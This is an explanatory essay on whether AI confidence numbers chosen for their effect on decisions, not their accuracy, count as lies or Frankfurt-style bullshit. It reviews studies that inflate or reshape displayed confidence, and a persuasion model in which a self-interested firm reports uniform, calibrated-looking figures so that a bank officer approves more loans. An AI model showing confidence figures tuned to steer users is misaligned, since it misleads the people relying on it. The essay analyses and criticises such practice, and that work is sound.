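# Are AI confidence numbers chosen for their effect on decisions bullshit rather than lies?

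## What is a confidence number chosen for its effect on decisions?

AI systems that advise people often display a probability that their answer is correct, called a confidence number. An image classifier may label a blood cell as cancerous and add "92%", and a weather model may predict a dry day and add "70%". A doctor, a loan officer or a couple planning an outdoor wedding reads both the answer and the number, then decides how far to rely on them.

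Designers usually try to make a confidence number accurate, but they can also choose it for its effect on people's decisions. A number chosen this way, with no separate reward for accuracy, is outcome-optimized confidence. For example, if a system is right 60% of the time but users decide better when it shows 80% than when it shows 60%, a designer who cares only about their decisions will show 80%.

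Such numbers are hard to judge by ordinary ideas of honesty. A liar asserts something he believes to be false. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another fault, bullshit, which is speaking without caring whether one's words are true and hiding that indifference. A displayed 80% chosen for how the user will likely react has something in common with both lies and bullshit, and judging it has to start with how engineers produce it.

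### Calibration

A model's confidence numbers are calibrated when they match how often its answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers shown at 70% are right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and a single 70% can't be checked by itself because that answer is either right or wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical failure, in which a model forecasts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days but it rains on only 70% of those days. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way until engineers correct them.

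The usual summary of the error is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort a system's answers into bins according to their confidence numbers. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share correct and conf is the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of zero. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 50 of them at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. If 35 of the 90% answers and 30 of the 60% answers are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and zero, and the ECE is 0.10.

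Correcting a miscalibrated model is fairly routine. Engineers compare its raw numbers with outcomes in held-back cases and fit a curve that maps one to the other. Nizri and colleagues used one such method, isotonic regression, to cut the ECE of a rain-forecasting network from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed at just under 80%. But calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a model meets the weakest form of calibration if it gives every case the overall average. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announced 50% every morning would be calibrated.

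### Why people misuse accurate numbers

Experiments give little support to the idea that better calibrated confidence numbers lead to better decisions. Nizri and colleagues showed online workers 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Other workers played bank officers deciding on loans. Calibrating the model left the link between its forecasts and people's actions almost unchanged, slightly stronger for rain and slightly weaker for loans. Nalisnick and colleagues, reviewing earlier user studies, cite one in which calibrated and uncalibrated confidence numbers helped people equally.

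People discount advice, which is part of the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, which found that radiologists working with AI predictions gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also overlooked the overlap between the two. If a doctor and a program both react to the same shadow on a scan, their opinions together provide less evidence than two independent opinions would.

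People also seem to distort the probabilities they read. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions and large ones too little. Someone who reads 90% may act as if it meant 80%.

A third difficulty would remain even for a user free of such biases, and it comes from what the user knows and the AI does not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, describe it in terms of two confidences, the AI's (a) and the person's own (h). A sensible person becomes more inclined to believe something as either of them rises. Yet calibration of a on its own does not guarantee that the real probability rises too. Imagine that among patients for whom the program gives 60% and the doctor is doubtful, 70% have the disease, while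 among patients for whom the program gives 70% and the doctor is fairly sure, only 50% have it. The program may be perfectly calibrated over all patients, and a doctor who trusts higher numbers more will still rank these two groups the wrong way round. The largest reversal of this sort is the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | a, h) − P(Y = 1 | a′, h′)], over all pairs with a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

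In the example, the reversal is 0.20. As the error grows, even the best rule under which higher confidence leads to more belief can fall further short of the best possible decisions.

### The Stanford method

If people misread an accurate confidence number, a designer can teach them to read it better or change the number. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) introduced the idea of fitting the displayed number to people's reactions. They built a statistical model of how people respond to advice, then used a formula to alter the AI's number until the modelled people answered as well as possible.

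To get data for their model of people, the researchers recruited 246 US residents and gave each of them 32 questions with two possible answers. Depending on the task, participants placed a painting in one of two art periods, decided which of two American cities a photograph showed, judged whether a post from the forum site Reddit was sarcastic, or guessed a person's income level from census details. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale whose ends stood for the two answers and whose midpoint stood for complete uncertainty. A marker on the same scale then showed the AI's advice, and participants could adjust their response. Confidence in a correct answer raised their pay, and confidence in a wrong one lowered it.

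In about half of the cases, people did not change their response. The share who changed it ranged from 35% for sarcasm to 56% for cities. The researchers therefore split the response to advice into two stages. An "activation" model estimates the probability that a person reacts, and an "integration" model estimates how far and in which direction a person who reacts will move. Both are small neural networks that take as inputs the person's first response, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice agrees with that response, and background facts such as age, education and opinion of AI. On data kept out of training, the integration model accounted for 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

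Together the two networks predict how costly a person's final answer will be. Let r₁ be the first response, r₂ the predicted response of someone who reacts, q the probability of reacting and y the correct answer. L is a penalty (the cross-entropy loss) that grows as a person puts more confidence in the wrong answer. Then:

expected penalty = (1 − q) × L(r₁, y) + q × L(r₂, y)

The display affects this penalty through q and r₂, which both depend on the confidence of the advice that the person sees. The remaining step is to find the display that minimizes the penalty.

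The formula for the display works on log-odds. If the AI gives an answer probability p, its log-odds are A = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The display then shows

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula returns the AI's original number. Raising α makes the displayed number rise faster as the AI's own confidence grows, and raising β adds a fixed boost to every piece of advice. The sign term keeps the recommended answer the same, so the formula can change only how sure the AI looks.

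Suppose, for example, that α = 1 and β = 1. An answer at 60% has log-odds of about 0.41. Adding 1 gives 1.41, which corresponds to about 80%. For an answer at 90%, the log-odds rise from about 2.20 to 3.20, which corresponds to about 96%. Even an answer barely above 50% is shown at about 73%. If the AI was calibrated before the adjustment, its 60% answers are still right six times in ten, so the displayed confidence is about 20 points too high.

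To find α and β, the researchers froze the two networks and used an optimization routine to minimize the average penalty over all the recorded responses. The calculation uses the correct answer y only to score the person's final response. No term compares the displayed number with how often the AI is right at that level of confidence, which is why the result counts as outcome-optimized. The fitted β was large, so the display jumps at the midpoint from fairly confident in one answer to fairly confident in the other, with almost nothing in between. Vodrahalli and colleagues interpret this to mean that advice doesn't help people until it reaches a certain level of confidence.

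They also work through a simplified case that shows why overstatement can help. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer only when it is at least ten points more confident than she is. She is 70% sure of her own answer, and the AI recommends the other one with 75% confidence. She keeps her answer if the display shows 75%, but switches if it shows a little over 80%. If the AI is right often enough, the benefit of switching justifies the exaggeration. When the AI's confidence is close to 50%, it does not, and the best display shows the number unchanged. With a different pattern of human error, the same calculation favors understating the AI's confidence.

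### What the test found

The researchers then recruited 50 new US participants for each of the four tasks and randomly assigned them to see the original or the altered numbers. The original numbers were roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. On nearly all the tasks, people who saw the altered numbers gained more from the advice, both in accuracy and in confidence in correct answers. A British sample, again of 50 people per task, did the painting and city tasks with the curve fitted to American data. Final accuracy in this sample was 5.2 percentage points higher with the altered numbers (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). With the American and British data combined, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

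In a smaller comparison in the paper's appendix, a hundred people did the painting task, each with one of four displays. After adjusting for differences in people's first responses, advice raised accuracy by 19.0 points with the original numbers and by 28.5 points with the fitted curve. It raised accuracy by 29.1 points in another group, who saw a marker that always stood at 0.95 on a scale from 0 (unsure) to 1 (certain). That marker didn't show which answers were shaky, yet people did as well with it as with the fitted curve. The groups had only 23 to 28 members, so small differences between them mean little. Still, much of the benefit seems to have come from getting people to take the advice at all, and rather little from telling them when to take it.

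The experiment's set-up favoured that outcome. The "AI" was the averaged answers of earlier participants who had worked without advice, and it was usually more accurate than the people it advised. On paintings it was right 90% of the time, against 64% for people alone, and on cities 87% against 71%. Almost anything that makes people defer more often to such an adviser will raise their accuracy. If the adviser were less accurate than its user, the same push could lower accuracy. The gains in the experiment were larger on the tasks where the advice was more accurate.

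Participants also had no way to notice the exaggeration. They knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time overall, but nobody told them after each question whether they or the AI had been correct. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn to correct a distorted number when they get such feedback. None of the four tasks required professional expertise either, so the results provide little evidence about doctors or loan officers.

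Vodrahalli and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as an initial exploration. They wrote that the method was not yet fit for practical use and acknowledged in an ethical note that the altered numbers can mislead. James Zou, the senior author, made a stronger claim in *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He said that an uncalibrated AI that seems confident "ends up being more beneficial for the human user". The data support that claim for an adviser who knows more than the user, over 32 questions without feedback.

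### Later systems

Research on how calibrated and miscalibrated scores affect decisions is still limited, according to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. The systems of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what their designers want the number to achieve, and in whether they let it deviate from the true frequency to achieve it.

The closest successor is the second half of the study by Nizri and colleagues. They dropped the custom-built model of human behaviour and borrowed a curve from prospect theory, which gives the weight w that a stated probability p carries in people's decisions:

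w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They set γ to 0.71, a value that other researchers had estimated for Americans. At that value, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The system first calibrates its number, then uses an approximate inverse of the curve to find the figure that people will treat as the calibrated one. In both the rain and the loan task (150 and 175 participants), decisions tracked the forecasts more closely with this display than with the merely calibrated one. People's ratings of their trust in the system did not change. The study measured how closely people followed the forecasts, and following them more closely is an improvement only if they are reliable. But the distortion on the screen is supposed to cancel a distortion in the reader and leave the reader with the accurate figure, a defense that Vodrahalli and colleagues could not make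 so easily. Whether this works for any particular reader is less certain, because the system uses one value of γ for everybody.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that a designer can tune a number to its users and keep it calibrated. In their card game, each of 703 players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, estimated the chance that a card drawn from the pile would be red, saw the AI's number and then guessed the colour. The AI was perfectly calibrated by construction. The researchers controlled which cards players saw, so that their estimates fitted well with the AI's number in some groups and badly in another. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the well-fitting groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

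They then tried to repair the AI's numbers for the badly fitting group. Using games that other participants had played, they sorted the cases by the player's own confidence and the AI's number, then replaced the AI's number for each combination with the average share of red cards in those cases. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while the ECE hardly changed, from 0.036 to 0.033. Players matched the best guess slightly more often, by about 0.02, with strong evidence for those who had started with the right guess and weak evidence for those who had not. The repaired number is still a frequency, but for the narrower class of cases that share the same original AI number and the same level of user confidence. Because observed frequencies determine every value, the method does not count as outcome-optimized confidence, even though its purpose is to improve decisions. Its benefit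 was much smaller than the one the Stanford group reported, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

Two papers extend this approach. Gao et al. (2026), in *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration*, adjust the AI's confidence so that different groups of users benefit more equally from it, and report that this did not reduce the overall benefit on four real-world tasks. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that the best decision rule takes less experience to learn when the AI's confidence and the user's are perfectly aligned.

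Language models often express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I believe", which poses a variant of the problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's hedges and evaluates the result by the confidence a reader would perceive, using three language models in place of human readers. As in the Stanford study, the designers are interested in the effect on the reader, but they want the reader to get an accurate impression of how reliable the answer is.

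Confidence numbers could also be chosen to teach people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices learned to judge the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. They practised with a neural network that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original numbers, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated numbers, mostly close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only the network's verdicts. All three groups then took a test without the AI. Only the group that had seen the overcautious numbers became better calibrated, with its average calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (zero is perfect). Its ability to classify cells improved no more than that of the other groups. The network had picked up its caution from the human judgments in its training data, and nobody had tuned it for teaching.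 But the result gives a designer who wants to train people's judgment a reason to understate the AI's confidence, whereas the Stanford group found a reason to overstate it.

In all these cases the designer wants something that the user would presumably also want. Feng and Tang (2025) drop that assumption in *Persuasive Calibration*. In their mathematical model, a designer with interests of her own sends predictions to a user who takes them at face value, and the predictions' ECE may not exceed a fixed limit. In the basic version, where the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction and the action it triggers, the predictions that serve her best are too high when the true probability is high, too low when it is low, and exact in between.

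Such a designer can influence decisions even with a calibration error budget of zero. The model then reduces to what economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a receiver by choosing how much detail to reveal. Suppose that a software firm earns a fee for every loan, and that a bank officer approves any applicant whose chance of repaying is at least 70%. Of 100 applicants, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. If the software reports those figures, the officer approves 50 loans. If it reports 70% for everyone, the officer approves all 100, and the number is perfectly calibrated because 70 of the 100 can be expected to repay. If the officer's threshold were 75%, the firm could get every loan approved by reporting 75% for everyone, with an ECE of 0.05. An auditor who looked only at calibration would find nothing wrong with the 70% figure and very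 little wrong with the 75% figure, although the firm chose both purely for their effect on the officer.

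## What is bullshit, and how does it differ from lying?

Whether the loan firm that reports 70% for every applicant is lying, bullshitting or doing neither depends on what those words mean. Philosophers largely agree about the core of lying. They have argued about bullshit since Frankfurt published *On bullshit* as an essay in 1986, and more so after he reissued it as a book in 2005 and it became a bestseller. They still have no agreed definition of it, according to Zubia Landa's *On bullshit and lies* (2025).

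### Lying

In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) define lying as asserting what one believes to be false, whether or not it is false. A railway clerk who misreads the timetable and says that the last train has gone has made a mistake but has not lied. Suppose instead that he thinks the train is still to come, says it has gone to get rid of a passenger, and turns out to be right because the train left early. Frankfurt notes that accounts of lying differ on such cases. Some require a lie to be false, while on others the clerk has lied because he believed his statement was false and meant to deceive.

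Many accounts of lying also require an intention to deceive. Bald-faced lies are a problem for these accounts because the speaker does not expect anyone to believe them. For example, a boy may tell his mother that he never touched the cake even though she has just watched him eat it. He is lying if lying only requires asserting what one believes to be false, but not if it also requires an attempt to deceive.

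Most liars have a purpose beyond deceiving. Stokke and Fallis imagine that Ben invites Jerry to dinner. Jerry has no plans but would rather stay home and watch television, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. They call this an ordinary lie because Jerry wants Ben to believe one particular thing, which happens to be false, and would have been glad if it were true. St. Augustine kept the name "real lie" for a much rarer case, a lie told purely for the pleasure of deceiving. Children who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun are real liars in his sense, because they want the stranger to believe something false and don't care which wrong direction they give.

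### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt's best-known example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders received. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings and proper humility before God. He is not trying to change what anyone believes about American history. He may believe what he says or may never have thought about it, but his views about the founders don't explain why he is saying it.

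Frankfurt illustrates the fault with an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal, in hospital after having her tonsils out, told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied with disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurd if it was serious, but he thinks it identifies a real fault. Wittgenstein thought Pascal was describing her feeling without even trying to get it right. She was not lying, since she did feel awful, and she had not made a careless slip either. Frankfurt takes such "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

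People who are indifferent to the truth in this way can still work hard. Frankfurt finds his purest examples in advertising, public relations and politics, and he calls the people who produce them "exquisitely sophisticated craftsmen". They use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to make every word and image have exactly the effect they want. Engineers who fit a display to recorded human reactions could fairly be described the same way. *Bullshit Advertising* (Johnson, 2010) takes a more everyday example from the writer Laura Penny, the recording that tells callers on hold "your call is important to us". The company chose that message for the impression it makes, without regard to whether it was true, and nobody there decided to deceive callers about how much they matter.

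Frankfurt says that liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to tell us the truth, but conceal different facts about themselves. The liar conceals that he wants us to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter conceals that he has little interest in whether his words are true. The bullshitter misrepresents "what he is up to", even if he deceives no one about his subject or his own beliefs.

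Talk that is indifferent to truth is harmless when nobody pretends otherwise. In what Americans call a bull session, friends try out opinions about religion, politics or sex to see how it feels to voice them, and everybody present knows they aren't committed to what they say. Frankfurt says that this talk is like bullshit in being partly unconcerned with truth, but without the pretence.

It follows that bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. A bullshitter also needs no opinion about the facts, since he picks out or makes up whatever suits him. A liar has to think he knows the truth to steer people away from it, so in a way he responds to it. Frankfurt bases his claim that bullshit is worse for truth than lying on this contrast. But he adds that the bullshitter may pay attention to the facts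 insofar as they affect his chances of getting away with what he says, so a speaker who checks some facts for strategic reasons can still be a bullshitter.

Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, points out that when Frankfurt describes bullshit, he sometimes means that the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true, and sometimes that the speaker doesn't care whether the audience believes it. A speaker can care about one without caring about the other. For example, a political canvasser may badly want a voter to believe that her party will make housing cheaper and have no idea whether it will.

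Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, goes further and drops Frankfurt's central idea, that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth. On his reading, liars deceive by what they explicitly assert, while bullshitters deceive by what they insinuate. He imagines an agency team making a commercial that gives viewers the impression that scientists have found a weight-loss pill safe and effective, without ever saying so. One member of the team, Winnie, knows that the impression is false. Another, Edwina, has been so absorbed in maximizing sales that she has never asked whether it is true. Both are bullshitting in Reitsma's sense, but only Edwina has the indifference that made Frankfurt's bullshitter a new kind of character.

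### When a lie is also bullshit

In the original essay, Frankfurt wrote as if no statement could be both a lie and bullshit. A lie requires a belief that the statement is false, whereas bullshit, he said, rests on no belief about its truth. He changed his mind in 2002, in a reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, because of advertisers. He presumed that they generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, which makes their advertisements bullshit. But they may also happen to know unwelcome facts about the product, and if they then choose to say something they know is false, they end up "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

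The concession makes sense because a person can know that a statement is false without its falsity influencing whether she makes it. Stokke and Fallis illustrate this with a variation on the Fourth of July speech, in which the orator tells the story of the young George Washington chopping down a cherry tree. She has done extensive biographical research and firmly believes the story is false, but she tells it because it makes her look patriotic. They judge her to be both lying and bullshitting.

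That verdict depends on their definition of lying. The orator does not care whether anyone believes the story. When Frankfurt first described his own orator, he said that the man would be lying only if he intended to give the audience beliefs he regarded as false. By that standard, the cherry-tree speech contains no lie, even though the speaker disbelieves every word. So people who agree about a speaker's state of mind can still disagree about whether she lied, if only one of them thinks lying requires an intention to deceive.

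Some philosophers define lying and bullshit so that no statement can be both. Easwaran defines an honest speaker as one who believes what she says and whose main intention involves getting the hearer to believe it too, by trusting her honesty. A liar has the same intention but believes the statement is false. Everyone else who makes a statement is bullshitting. Under these definitions, some famous falsehoods that others call lies count as bullshit. In the film *Spartacus*, a Roman general demands to know which of his prisoners led the slave revolt, and one man after another declares "I am Spartacus!" They want to stop him from finding out, and don't expect him to believe them all. The philosopher Roy Sorensen counts their declarations as lies of a special sort, while Easwaran counts them as bullshit. Easwaran says he is after a useful concept and does not claim to capture ordinary usage exactly.

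### Careful speakers and careless believers

Other critics point to people who seem to be bullshitting even though they care whether their words are true. Carson (2016), in *Frankfurt and Cohen on bullshit, bullshiting, deception, lying*, examines Frankfurt's claims that bullshit requires an intention to deceive, that it falls short of lying and that its essence is a lack of concern with truth. One of his counterexamples is a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support abortion rights. An interviewer asks whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who back *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected those rights until 2022. She replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a venerable institution and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, explains that she takes care to say nothing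 false because being caught in a falsehood on television would hurt her. Yet her reply seems to be bullshit because it doesn't answer the question.

In 2017 Stokke and Fallis proposed a definition that covers the politician. They treat conversation as a joint inquiry in which people pool true information to find out what the world is like. The inquiry addresses "questions under discussion", such as when the bus leaves. On their definition, someone bullshits with respect to a question when she offers a statement as an answer to it without caring whether her evidence suggests the answer is true or false. The politician cares that each sentence is true, but not whether she gives the interviewer a true answer or a false one. An ordinary liar does care, because she wants the question settled with a particular answer that she believes is false.

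Cova thinks this definition counts too many people as bullshitters. He imagines Bob, whose illness gives him very good days and very bad ones. Bob is tired of people asking how he is, so he always says "fine" without thinking about it. By the 2017 definition he is bullshitting, and so is almost anyone who answers a greeting automatically. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, observes that philosophers also have conflicting intuitions about evasive answers like the politician's, and warns that some of these disputes may never end if the parties can't agree on which examples a definition has to fit.

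Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, argues that people who sincerely believe what they say can also bullshit. On his view, astrology would be bullshit even if every astrologer were sincere. A sincere astrologer wants her statements to be true, so she is not indifferent, but she doesn't take the trouble to find out whether they are. Moberger therefore defines bullshit as claims made with a culpable lack of epistemic conscientiousness, meaning a blameworthy failure to take care over whether one's claims are true. Indifference is one form of this failure, and wishful or sloppy thinking is another.

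Since everyone is careless at times, he sets a minimum level of carelessness for bullshit, though he doubts that anyone can state it precisely. His rule of thumb is to look for systematic use of familiar fallacies, such as cherry-picking evidence or attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view. The carelessness must also be "culpable", which rules out an actor reciting lines, who asserts nothing, and a person in acute psychosis, who temporarily cannot respond to reasons. Whether a belief is bullshit therefore depends on the circumstances in which someone holds it. The belief that the Earth is flat is bullshit today, but it was presumably reasonable for prehistoric people.

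Johnson reached a similar view by considering student essays. A student who writes a hopelessly confused paper wants a good grade and knows that she needs to say true things to get it, so she has some concern for the truth. Teachers still call the paper bullshit if she could have done better with more effort. On Johnson's definition, a person bullshits if and only if (1) she asserts a proposition, explicitly or implicitly; (2) in asserting it, or earlier in coming to accept it, she lets a competing interest override or replace any impartial interest in the truth; (3) she has no excuse for doing so; and (4) if she asserts the proposition explicitly, she does not believe it is false, since otherwise she would be lying.

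The word "competing" matters because someone can care about truth only as a means to another goal without bullshitting, as long as that goal does not push the truth aside. Johnson considers a scientist who wants fame above all and publishes sound research to get it. She is not a bullshitter, because her ambition gave her a reason to get things right and she followed the rules of honest research. Similarly, a game show contestant tries to give true answers in order to win the prize money.

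Johnson illustrates the condition about excuses with two journalists whom militants abducted in Gaza in 2006. He imagines the kidnappers forcing them at gunpoint to declare that a verse of the Koran is true, when neither man knows what it says. The journalists would be putting survival ahead of truth, but nobody would blame them, so he doesn't count the declaration as bullshit.

Briciu defines bullshit as carelessness about one's evidence, without reference to truth or intention. In an example he takes from Stokke, Lisa and two friends are planning a fishing trip to a lake she knows nothing about. Carried away by excitement, she tells them the fishing there is outstanding. She hopes it is true and she isn't scheming, but she has no grounds for saying it. Briciu thinks the bullshitter's main fault is unreliability. On his view, we can call a claim bullshit without knowing the speaker's motives,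 but we have to judge how much evidence the subject required and how much the speaker had.

### Promises, warnings and signs

Frankfurt's account covers statements. Easwaran extends it to other uses of words, such as promises, warnings, apologies and questions. Each such act, he argues, has a characteristic intention and an attitude that makes it sincere. Someone who warns intends her audience to be careful, and the sincere attitude is the belief that there is a danger. Someone who promises intends the hearer to expect her to act, and the sincere attitude is the intention to do so. An act is earnest if both are present. It is insincere, the equivalent of a lie, if the speaker has the characteristic intention but an attitude contrary to the sincere one, as when someone with no dog puts up a "beware of the dog" sign. In all other cases it is bullshit.

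One of Easwaran's examples is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to post warnings if their premises contain certain chemicals linked to cancer or birth defects. The signs went up in gas stations, restaurants, apartment buildings and Disneyland, and people learned to ignore them. Many owners posted them to comply with the law, without expecting anyone to take more care, and often had no opinion about whether the chemicals were dangerous. Easwaran therefore calls the signs bullshit warnings, but he does not conclude that they are worthless. Since 2018 a sign has had to name the chemicals, and some customers now learn something useful from it. The state, which wrote the rules, may also believe the chemicals are dangerous even if the building's owner does not.

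This extension matters for any display that works more like a warning or a recommendation than a report. Easwaran also allows for mixed motives, and suggests that bullshit may come in degrees, depending on how strongly a speaker wants to be believed compared with her other aims. For example, someone who shares a news story about an injustice may want her friends both to believe it and to admire her for sharing it.

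### Bullshit as a product

All the definitions so far depend on the speaker's aims, her beliefs or the care she has taken. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, pointed out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives two meanings of the noun. One is trivial or insincere talk, which is close to what Frankfurt had in mind. The other is nonsense or rubbish, and a text can be rubbish whatever its author was thinking. Someone who cares about the truth may read bullshit of this second kind, believe it and repeat it honestly.

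Cohen was interested in a kind of academic writing he had met among French Marxists. He defined it as discourse that is unclear and that nobody can make clear, because anything that looks like a successful clarification is no longer recognizable as a version of the original. As a partial test, he proposed adding or removing the word "not". If the sentence seems just as plausible afterwards, it is unclear in this way. To exclude good poetry, he added that the text must also be unable to suggest fruitful thoughts. He thought that grossly bad arguments could also make a text bullshit, as could clear claims that nobody could ever check, such as the remark that people today spend much more time thinking about sex than people did a century ago.

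Cohen offered this as a second kind of bullshit, alongside the kind Frankfurt had described. Reitsma notes that Frankfurt accepted that this second kind exists. But according to the magazine Prospect, Frankfurt complained that Cohen relied on the word "clear" while refusing to define it. Johnson adds that Cohen's definition would cover the disconnected ravings of a person who is mentally ill, which few people would call bullshit. He thinks a speaker must at least be capable of caring about the truth to be bullshitting.

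Cova defends a broader account of the product. He begins with a comedian's joke about a French restaurant that listed fish and potatoes as "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Whoever wrote the menu was careful about the truth and would never have used that name for venison. Similarly, a student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet may write in her résumé that she was responsible for data management and integrity. That is accurate in a sense, but most people would still call it bullshit. Definitions based on indifference or carelessness don't fit either writer well.

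On Cova's definition, a claim is bullshit if it is presented as, or at first seems to be, an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent inquirer would find it much less interesting on closer inspection. This inquirer is a layperson who understands the terms, reasons decently and knows what most people around her know. She asks what the claim really means, then looks up whatever is easy to check. She may find that the claim is meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence or beside the point. A bold scientific hypothesis that a colleague refutes after years of effort is not bullshit, because a minimally competent inquirer would not have seen its weakness.

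Cova also argues against the speaker-based accounts. In his example, John believes whatever he hears in television documentaries. In one case he hears that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in the other that it doesn't work. He repeats each claim with equal confidence and equally little checking. It seems right to call the first claim bullshit and odd to call the second bullshit, yet John's attitude to the truth is the same in both cases. It is hard to separate the two claims with a definition based only on how John came to speak. Cova's definition also covers sentences that a computer program has assembled at random, where there may be no speaker whose indifference could explain the fault.

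Cova's account also counts some lies as bullshit, but only when the claim seems remarkable. If a cheating husband says that he had lunch with Bob from accounting, he is only lying, but if he says that he had lunch with Barack Obama, his lie is also bullshit. This differs greatly from Frankfurt's account, because the two lies may have the same motive, and a speaker who is wholly indifferent to truth can avoid producing bullshit by keeping her claims modest. Cova accepts that people can bullshit without producing bullshit. If a public figure correctly condemned wrongdoing purely to improve his image, Cova would say that he was bullshitting but that his statements were not bullshit.

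### Testing for indifference

If bullshit depends on the speaker's indifference to truth, we need a way to tell when a speaker is indifferent. Not valuing truth for its own sake is too broad a test. Cova notes that it would make nearly all liars bullshitters, since only those Augustine calls real liars tell falsehoods because they are false. It would also make a bullshitter of an honest scientist who seeks the truth in order to win a Nobel Prize.

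Stokke and Fallis compare Jerry, who invented a dinner with his mother, with Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella. Louise knows that Tom is going to Chicago and tells him that it is always raining there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. Jerry and Louise both say something they believe to be false and want the listener to believe it. Neither is bullshitting by the 2017 definition, because each wants a question settled in a particular way. Easwaran's definitions give the same result. Some people still feel that Louise is closer to the cherry-tree orator than Jerry is, and in 2025 Stokke and Fallis explored a test that would explain why.

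The test concerns the speaker's reasons. A speaker S is not guided by the truth in saying p if both of these hold:

- if S believed p, S would say it for reasons R;
- if S believed p to be false, S would say it for the same reasons R.

The orator fits this description. She believes that the cherry-tree story is false and tells it to look patriotic. If she had believed it, she would have told it for the same reason, and her statement would have been truthful only by accident. Louise arguably fits too. If she had believed that it was always raining in Chicago, she would still have said so to sell the umbrella. Jerry doesn't fit, because his reason for speaking would have changed. He says he is having dinner with his mother to get out of the invitation without hurting Ben. If he really had been having dinner with her, he would have said so because it was true.

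On this view, Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis add that a speaker can be guided by the truth and still have other reasons to speak, such as to persuade, comfort or advise. It is enough that her reasons for saying something differ between similar situations where she believes it and where she doesn't.

An obvious objection is that Louise might be just like Jerry. If she had believed it would rain, perhaps she would have said so because it was true, and been pleased to make a sale as well. Stokke and Fallis reply that even if Louise had believed it, Tom could fairly complain that she was only telling him about the rain to sell the umbrella. But if Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, it would be strange for Ben to complain that he was only saying so to escape the invitation. Ben might suspect that Jerry would have lied if necessary,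 but that is a complaint about Jerry's general trustworthiness.

This answer is tentative, and it relies on details that the story leaves open. If the shopkeeper likes to see her customers properly equipped, she would have had a different reason for mentioning real rain, and the test would clear her of bullshitting even if she lied this time. If she recites the same line to every traveler, she would fail the test. In both cases, she could say the same words to Tom and hold the same beliefs about Chicago. To tell the cases apart, one has to know why she would have spoken if she had believed the opposite, and a single conversation rarely reveals that.

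The test also leaves out concealment, which Frankfurt thought essential to bullshit. An umbrella seller who openly admitted that she would say anything about the weather to make a sale would still not be guided by the truth. But she would not be hiding this, so on Frankfurt's account she would not be a bullshitter.

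## Does a system optimized for outcomes care whether its number is accurate?

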